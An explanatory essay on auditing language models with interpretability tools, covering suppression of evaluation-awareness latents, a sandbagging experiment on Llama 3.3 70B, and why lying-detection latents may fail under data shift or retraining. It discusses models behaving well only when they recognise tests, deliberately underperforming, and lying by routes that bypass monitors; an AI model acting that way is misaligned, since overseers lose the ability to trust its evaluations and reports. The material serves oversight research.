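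Laboratories have started to intervene on models' recognition that they are being evaluated. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The researchers found that the model became more aware of evaluations later in training, and that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, fired more often. They then steered the model along these latents. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's activations for signs of awareness that the model did not put into words, and studied the effect of suppressing them.

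The latents in the earlier edits were the subject of the audit, but here auditors suppress latents for evaluation to see how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test. If misbehaviour increases after the edit, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. But the edit may also have weakened the model's caution directly, which is plausible for a latent about AI safety. Auditors can test for this by comparing the edit with edits of the same length along unrelated latents, and by checking that it does not cause misbehaviour on ordinary prompts that the model never took for tests.

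The need for such controls is clearest in work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* describes an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model answered 58.6% correctly under one system prompt and 15.6% under another that made it sandbag. The researchers wanted to find out whether steering with latents for deception or evaluation awareness could recover the hidden ability, and whether it would work better than steering with random latents. One candidate latent had the label "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage".

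A random comparison is essential here because the questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. An edit that only made the model guess could therefore raise its accuracy from 15.6% to 25%, closing 22% of the gap between the two prompts, without recovering any knowledge. Accuracy well above 25% would be much better evidence that the model had been withholding knowledge, whatever the latent's label.

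### When the data change

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that causal interpretations often fail when the model meets inputs unlike those in the experiment. The same edit can have different effects on similar inputs, and several latents can influence one behaviour with no principled way to decide which is the real cause.

Their example of a shift is a latent for refusing requests. Researchers had identified it from chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise to text from the web. This shows that a latent's interpretation can depend on the data used to find it. It is less direct evidence that an intervention stops working, because it concerns what the latent represents rather than a change in its measured effect.

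A second example shows why intervening on a neuron may not reveal which concept it represents. Suppose a model translates English into Spanish, and one neuron determines whether it uses the masculine form for a doctor. In the data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it could represent "male", which would not be a bias. In either case, changing the neuron changes the gender of the translation. Only a new kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor, can tell the two apart.

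The lying latent has the same ambiguity if every lie in the experiment protects a secret. A latent for keeping secrets would also fire on each of these lies, and ablating it might stop them, because a model that no longer represents the secret has nothing to hide. To tell which latent they have found, auditors need a case where the model keeps a secret honestly, by declining to answer, and one where it lies without having a secret. A lying latent should fire only in the second case, and ablating it should change only the second answer.

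Lee and colleagues reply to the objection along these lines. They want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they treat predictiveness as what justifies acting on an interpretation. A predictive interpretation specifies what the model will do under conditions not yet tested, and it fails if the model does something else. They judge that sparse autoencoders may be falsifiable and predictive but are not reproducible, while probing is reproducible and may also be falsifiable and predictive. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the standards are reasonable.

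The objection doesn't favour a correlational criterion, however, because the deception probes that ranked denials of hazardous knowledge backwards involved no intervention and failed under the same sort of shift. Some causal results survive a change of data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's latents came from a model trained on bad financial advice, and they still reduced misalignment when the training data came from other domains, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. But the evaluation prompts stayed the same, so this doesn't show that the latents would control misbehaviour in very different conversations.

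Auditors should include prompts from the settings where people will use the model and report which settings they covered. They also need to repeat the tests after any further training, since the relapse in *BLOCK-EM* came from a change in the model rather than in the prompts. The table lists the evidence for each claim and what that evidence leaves uncertain. The entry for the control claim assumes that auditors fix the test in advance, as in the procedure for measuring coverage.

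| Audit claim | Required evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The latent warns us when the model lies. | The share of lies it catches and of honest replies it flags, at a fixed threshold, on new examples of each relevant kind of lie | It may miss other kinds of lie, and further training may silence it without making the model honest. |
| Changing the latent changes whether the model lies. | A predicted change in lying on new prompts, larger than with matched control latents, while replies stay coherent and other behaviour stays about the same | The model may lie by another route, and the effect may not carry over to other settings, other strengths or a retrained model. |
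| The model did not lie, because the latent never fired. | A measured hit rate for every relevant kind of lie, enough replies from realistic settings, tests for routes that bypass the latent, and a check on whether the model recognised the audit | The model may tell a kind of lie that nobody tested, or use a route that nobody found. |
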